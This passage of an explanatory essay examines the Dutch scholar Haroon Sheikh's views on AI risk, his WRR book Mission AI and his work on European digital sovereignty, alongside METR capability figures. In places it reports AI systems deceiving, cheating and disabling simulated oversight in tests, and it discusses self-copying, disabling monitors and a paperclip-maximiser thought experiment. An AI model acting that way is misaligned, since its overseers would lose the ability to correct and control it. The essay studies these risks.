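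The two figures are not directly comparable because they are based on different success rates and different tasks. The half-hour figure is for tasks that agents complete about 80% of the time, and the 27-hour figure is for tasks they complete half the time. At 50% success, the 2026 report's figure was just over two hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, which made them too short for the newest models. The 27-hour result comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

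Even the two-hour figure was out of date when the report came out. METR had put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), an early January podcast interview with METR researcher David Rein.

At the pace given in the 2026 report, one doubling every seven months, going from two hours to 27 would have taken about two years. It took roughly one year, because the report used evidence published before December 2025 and METR published the 27-hour figure on 20 November 2026. That fits METR's newer estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months. Bengio and colleagues had also projected that, if progress continued at its current rate, AI would complete well-defined software tasks of several days by 2030. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, so the best models can already complete such tasks, but only about half the time.

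Progress may be slower outside programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, but these were concentrated in those two fields. Models are easier to train in these fields because answers are easy to check automatically.

For loss of control, however, progress on software tasks matters a lot, because an AI system would need software skills to copy itself to other computers or disable the tools that monitor it. In early 2026, one reason to think AI could not escape human control was that agents could not work alone for long. That reason is now much weaker for software tasks.

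## What Sheikh has said in public about AI risk

Sheikh appears to have said nothing in public about the International AI Safety Report, its panel or Bengio, apart from listing his advisory role on his VU Amsterdam profile page. His comments on the drafts are not public. He may well have mentioned the report in his NRC Handelsblad column or in a talk, so the lack of known statements doesn't show what he thinks of it.

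Sheikh has said a lot about AI in general, much of it with WRR colleagues. Most of it concerns how a society absorbs a new technology and who controls it. Superintelligence and machines turning on people come up mainly in one chapter of *Mission AI*, which he and his co-authors wrote before ChatGPT existed.

### AI as a system technology

*Mission AI* is the fullest source, but it is not a personal statement. Prins, Sheikh and colleagues presented the Dutch original, *Opgave ai*, as advice to the government from the whole council. Six people wrote it, with Sheikh as one of two project coordinators, and the chapters are not credited to individual authors. Sheikh and colleagues adapted the English edition for foreign readers but did not update it, so its judgements about the state of AI date from 2021.

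The government had asked the WRR how AI affects public values and whether the state had the right instruments to deal with it, according to *Opgave AI*, an undated set of slides for the Digital Affairs committee of the Dutch House of Representatives. The WRR asked a more basic question, which was what kind of technology AI is. It concluded that AI is a system technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine. Such a technology can affect any public value, so a list of the values at risk would not have helped the government much.

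The WRR looked instead to earlier system technologies, where society and the technology had to adapt to each other, partly through standards and laws. Each time, some people insisted that governments should leave the technology alone, and governments later had to correct this. The WRR did not accept uncertainty about AI's effects as "an excuse to sit back", and wanted government to stay able to intervene and adjust. This is one answer to the evidence dilemma that favours acting early. *AI is here to stay, but how can we avoid undesirable consequences?*, an article in TU Delft's magazine Delta, quoted the WRR's warning that an unprepared country would "saddle society with a technology that will not serve our interests".

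From this history the WRR derived five tasks for government:

- **Demystification** means replacing myths about AI with knowledge. The WRR wanted officials to treat learning about AI as an explicit goal of using it, and to set up public registers of algorithms.
- **Contextualisation** means getting AI to work in a particular setting, which takes suitable data and networks as well as people with the skills to use it critically. The Dutch government's *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport 'Opgave AI'*, its formal response, lists a recommendation to choose a "Dutch AI identity", meaning areas in which the country would specialise.
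- **Engagement** means involving citizens and civil society. For example, the WRR wanted the people who live with the consequences of a government system to be able to report back to its developers.
- **Regulation** should cover the wider digital environment as well as individual products. The WRR wanted laws to address surveillance, the imbalance between public and private power, and the concentration of power.
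- **Positioning** concerns the country's competitiveness and security among other states.

The WRR also called for an AI coordination centre backed by a committee of ministers. Very little of this advice depends on how capable AI becomes, which helps explain why it has held up better than some of the forecasts in the same book. An algorithm register, for example, is as useful for a simple fraud-detection program as for a chatbot.

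### Superintelligence and malign machines

The chapter on demystification treats two predictions as myths: that AI will soon equal humans, and that malign AI could turn against them.

Sheikh and colleagues wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, was "still far beyond our reach". They thought competitions and demonstrations had misled people. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but nearly 95% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia pages, and a Texas cancer centre later dropped the system after some of its recommendations proved unsafe. Sheikh and colleagues borrowed a metaphor from the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, that climbing ever taller trees will never get anyone to the moon. They said AGI would need further fundamental breakthroughs, and until then they expected more systems that beat people at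 single tasks.

Sheikh and his colleagues still concluded that people should take the goal of AGI "very seriously indeed". The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Sheikh and his colleagues sided with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who replied that companies were already investing heavily in AGI, whereas nobody was yet colonising Mars.

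Sheikh and colleagues described all the AI of 2021 as narrow, but general-purpose AI arrived soon afterwards, largely through scaling, which took AI much further than the WRR had forecast. People still disagree about what counts as AGI, but "far beyond our reach" is no longer a good description of it.

Sheikh and colleagues were firmer about malign AI, calling the view that AI is developing along harmful lines "just a myth". They traced the fear through *Frankenstein* to ancient stories in which people are punished for creating life. In their view, people project a lust for power or a fear of death onto machines that have no reason to develop either. They quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and does not come with a wish to dominate. They also objected that malign AI presupposes AGI, and that speculating about it distracts from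 more immediate threats.

Sheikh and colleagues did take seriously the danger of a machine that is good at pursuing a badly chosen goal. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. They gave Russell's example of a social media algorithm designed to maximise clicks. People with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm could earn more by making its users more extreme, even if nobody intended it to.

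Another example that Sheikh and colleagues use weakens their argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which may wipe out humanity so that nobody can stop it from turning all matter into paper clips. Pinker asks why intelligent machines would want to take over. This machine has no lust for power and acts only because people are in its way, which is the same answer found in the early mathematical research on loss of control. Sheikh and colleagues used the example to warn about bad goals, without discussing whether such a machine would resist correction. Calling malign AI a myth is reasonable if "malign" means spiteful, but it doesn't settle whether people could lose control of AI.

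The chapter is also fairly optimistic about whether people can understand AI, despite its reputation as a "black box". Sheikh and his colleagues pointed out that people use the term for very different things. Sometimes only experts understand a system, and sometimes a company keeps its workings secret, which a change in the law could fix. Other systems perform too many calculations for anyone to trace easily. In some cases the logic itself might be incomprehensible to people, but even then they wondered whether people could work it out with enough time. They wanted readers to challenge anyone who used the term to suggest that control was impossible. The interim report was less optimistic, even about how well developers understand their own models.

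### Interviews and lectures after ChatGPT

By May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, Sheikh thought events had proved the WRR right. He told de Jong that its questions about "control and coordination" had "suddenly become very relevant". He seems to have meant control by government, because they were discussing whether the Netherlands had an AI strategy and he did not mention AI escaping human control.

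Sheikh complained that the Netherlands was too slow on investment as well as protection. He said the country had long left technology to the market and that its political system responds mainly to crises. He called Dutch investment "virtually insignificant" next to what China and the United States were spending. Others were calling for a pause in AI development that spring, but Sheikh was worried about falling behind.

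De Jong asked whether Europe could compete with China without sacrificing values such as privacy. Sheikh replied that innovation and protecting values were "perfectly compatible", and blamed Europe's position on a lack of ambition, strategy and capital. He agreed that people could be using privacy as an excuse, and thought it naive to assume that only Europeans worry about ethics. His claim that innovation and values are compatible is plausible for privacy, where a company can often design a product differently, but less obvious for some safety measures. For example, requiring proof of safety before release can delay a model, which would hinder a country trying to catch up quickly.

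*Artificial Intelligence*, the University of Twente's notice for an October 2023 lecture, said that Sheikh "debunks hypes and sci-fi scenarios". This is the organisers' wording, so it does not establish that he dismisses the larger risks. The notice mentioned predictions that AI would take a quarter of all jobs, speculation about "self-aware" AI, and the call for a six-month pause, but did not specify which of these he would reject. The Dutch engineering society KIVI's page for the same lecture, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, links to a recording, which is the place to look for his own answers.

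### Dependence on foreign technology

After joining the panel, Sheikh published mainly on Europe's dependence on other countries' technology. His short book *Atlas van de digitale wereld* is about European digital sovereignty and, unlike the WRR's advice, is his alone. The bookseller Schweitzer Online listed its publication date as about 18 June 2024, a month after the interim report. According to the publisher, Boom, Sheikh describes the digital world as a "stack" of layers and uses this model to analyse power.

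In March 2025 he returned to the subject with Corien Prins, in a factsheet for the House of Representatives. The Digital Affairs committee had asked how to define digital autonomy in AI and how to measure it. Sheikh and Prins (2025), in *Factsheet Digitale strategische autonomie*, advised against using a single definition, because autonomy can mean at least five things:

- Dutch or European companies are competitive in AI.
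- Other countries depend on a European company and have no good alternative.
- Governments or non-profit groups can offer public alternatives, whether or not these are competitive in the market.
- Governments can control foreign technology through laws and standards, such as the EU's AI Act.
- No foreign actor can disrupt the technology.

For example, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, is the undisputed world leader in its market, so the Netherlands is in a strong position by the second definition. But ASML needs critical parts from the United States and raw materials from China, and either country could disrupt its production. Sheikh and Prins considered full independence unrealistic and advised the committee to decide which dependencies the Netherlands could accept.

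They then assessed the Netherlands on five conditions for a strong AI sector. The country had leading scientists, though research was growing faster elsewhere. It was weaker than the United States at producing usable datasets. Its digital networks were good, but it relied heavily on the United States for advanced chips. This reliance had not yet caused problems but could in future. Companies had less access to patient capital than their American and Chinese competitors, and government support for AI seemed to have more momentum in many other countries. Sheikh and Prins named market share, patents and numbers of PhDs as possible indicators for the committee to measure, but gave no figures for them, so the factsheet does not show how dependent the country is.

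In the slides for *De geopolitiek van digitalisering*, a talk probably from mid-2025, Sheikh said that 80% of Europe's digital infrastructure is imported. He called the picture bad but not hopeless. The slides give no source for the figure and do not define "digital infrastructure". By the factsheet's reasoning, a single percentage is also of limited use, since a small import that nobody can replace may matter more than a large one with many suppliers.

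His proposed answer was the Eurostack, a European digital infrastructure project in which he is involved. He divided digital technology into seven layers, from raw materials, chips and networks, through the cloud and "intelligence", to applications and connected devices. Europe would need to work on all of them, because a European AI model that runs on American chips in an American cloud is still dependent. He suggested creating a European technology fund and using government purchasing to create demand. The factsheet draws a similar lesson from Stargate, the American data centre project, and from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose success Sheikh and Prins linked to combining AI with other digital technologies.

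Sheikh put quotation marks around the objection that legislation prevents innovation, and separately listed two "serious" obstacles, political unity and cost. He replied that Europe had never really tried and had achieved greater ideals before. That is more encouragement than argument, and it leaves open how much a full European stack would cost and who would pay.

In the slides, Sheikh used the Paris summit of February 2025 to illustrate American ambitions. He quoted a speech there by the American vice president, J.D. Vance, who declared the United States the leader in AI and warned against excessive regulation. The slides do not mention the 2025 report, although Bengio had prepared it for the same summit.

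### How his views compare with the reports

**Misuse.** Sheikh's statements overlap with the reports mainly on deception. In 2023 he wanted a population that could tell real from fake and was "not easily fooled", which would help against the scams and fake images that the interim report describes. The interview, factsheet and slides do not discuss whether AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The factsheet's concern about cybersecurity is that a foreign actor could disrupt the technology Europe relies on. The WRR's *Mission AI* devotes half a chapter to national security, which is more space than Sheikh has given the subject since.

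On loss of control, *Mission AI* and the safety reports agree that a system can do great damage without ill will, but they differ on how close the danger is. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), a Transformer interview for the launch of the 2026 report, Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Transformer listed early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested).

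The newer evidence partly supports what Sheikh and colleagues wrote in 2021. The models that disabled their simulated oversight were pursuing goals that researchers had given them, which is much closer to King Midas than to Frankenstein's monster. But the same tests are a reason to worry about machines escaping control well before AGI, which the chapter did not anticipate. Sheikh may have changed his mind since, but no statement by him on the subject from 2026 has been found.

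**Labour.** In a footnote, Sheikh and colleagues wrote that fears of mass layoffs had proved "a complete myth" with earlier system technologies. They still considered employment a key issue for AI and left it to their next chapter. The history is reassuring only if AI, like earlier technologies, leaves people plenty of work that machines cannot do, and a sufficiently general AI might not. Bengio and colleagues instead rely on recent employment data, which are mixed. Sheikh did not discuss job losses in the 2023 interview, the factsheet or the slides.

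Sheikh has discussed **concentration of power** more consistently than any other risk. In *Mission AI*, he and his co-authors criticised the belief that huge corporations and mass data collection are an unavoidable part of digital technology. They cited the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who found that publicly funded research had produced many components of the iPhone. The WRR recommended legislation against concentrated power. By 2025 his emphasis had moved from the power of companies over citizens to the power of the United States and China over Europe. While he was on the panel, the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report dropped the chapter on market concentration, the concern closest to his own work.

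A European stack could also affect the other risks. If European governments had their own chips, cloud and models, they could enforce safety rules without fearing that a foreign supplier would withdraw. But Europe would then have more companies racing to build the most capable models, which would leave less time for testing. The factsheet and the slides do not address this trade-off.
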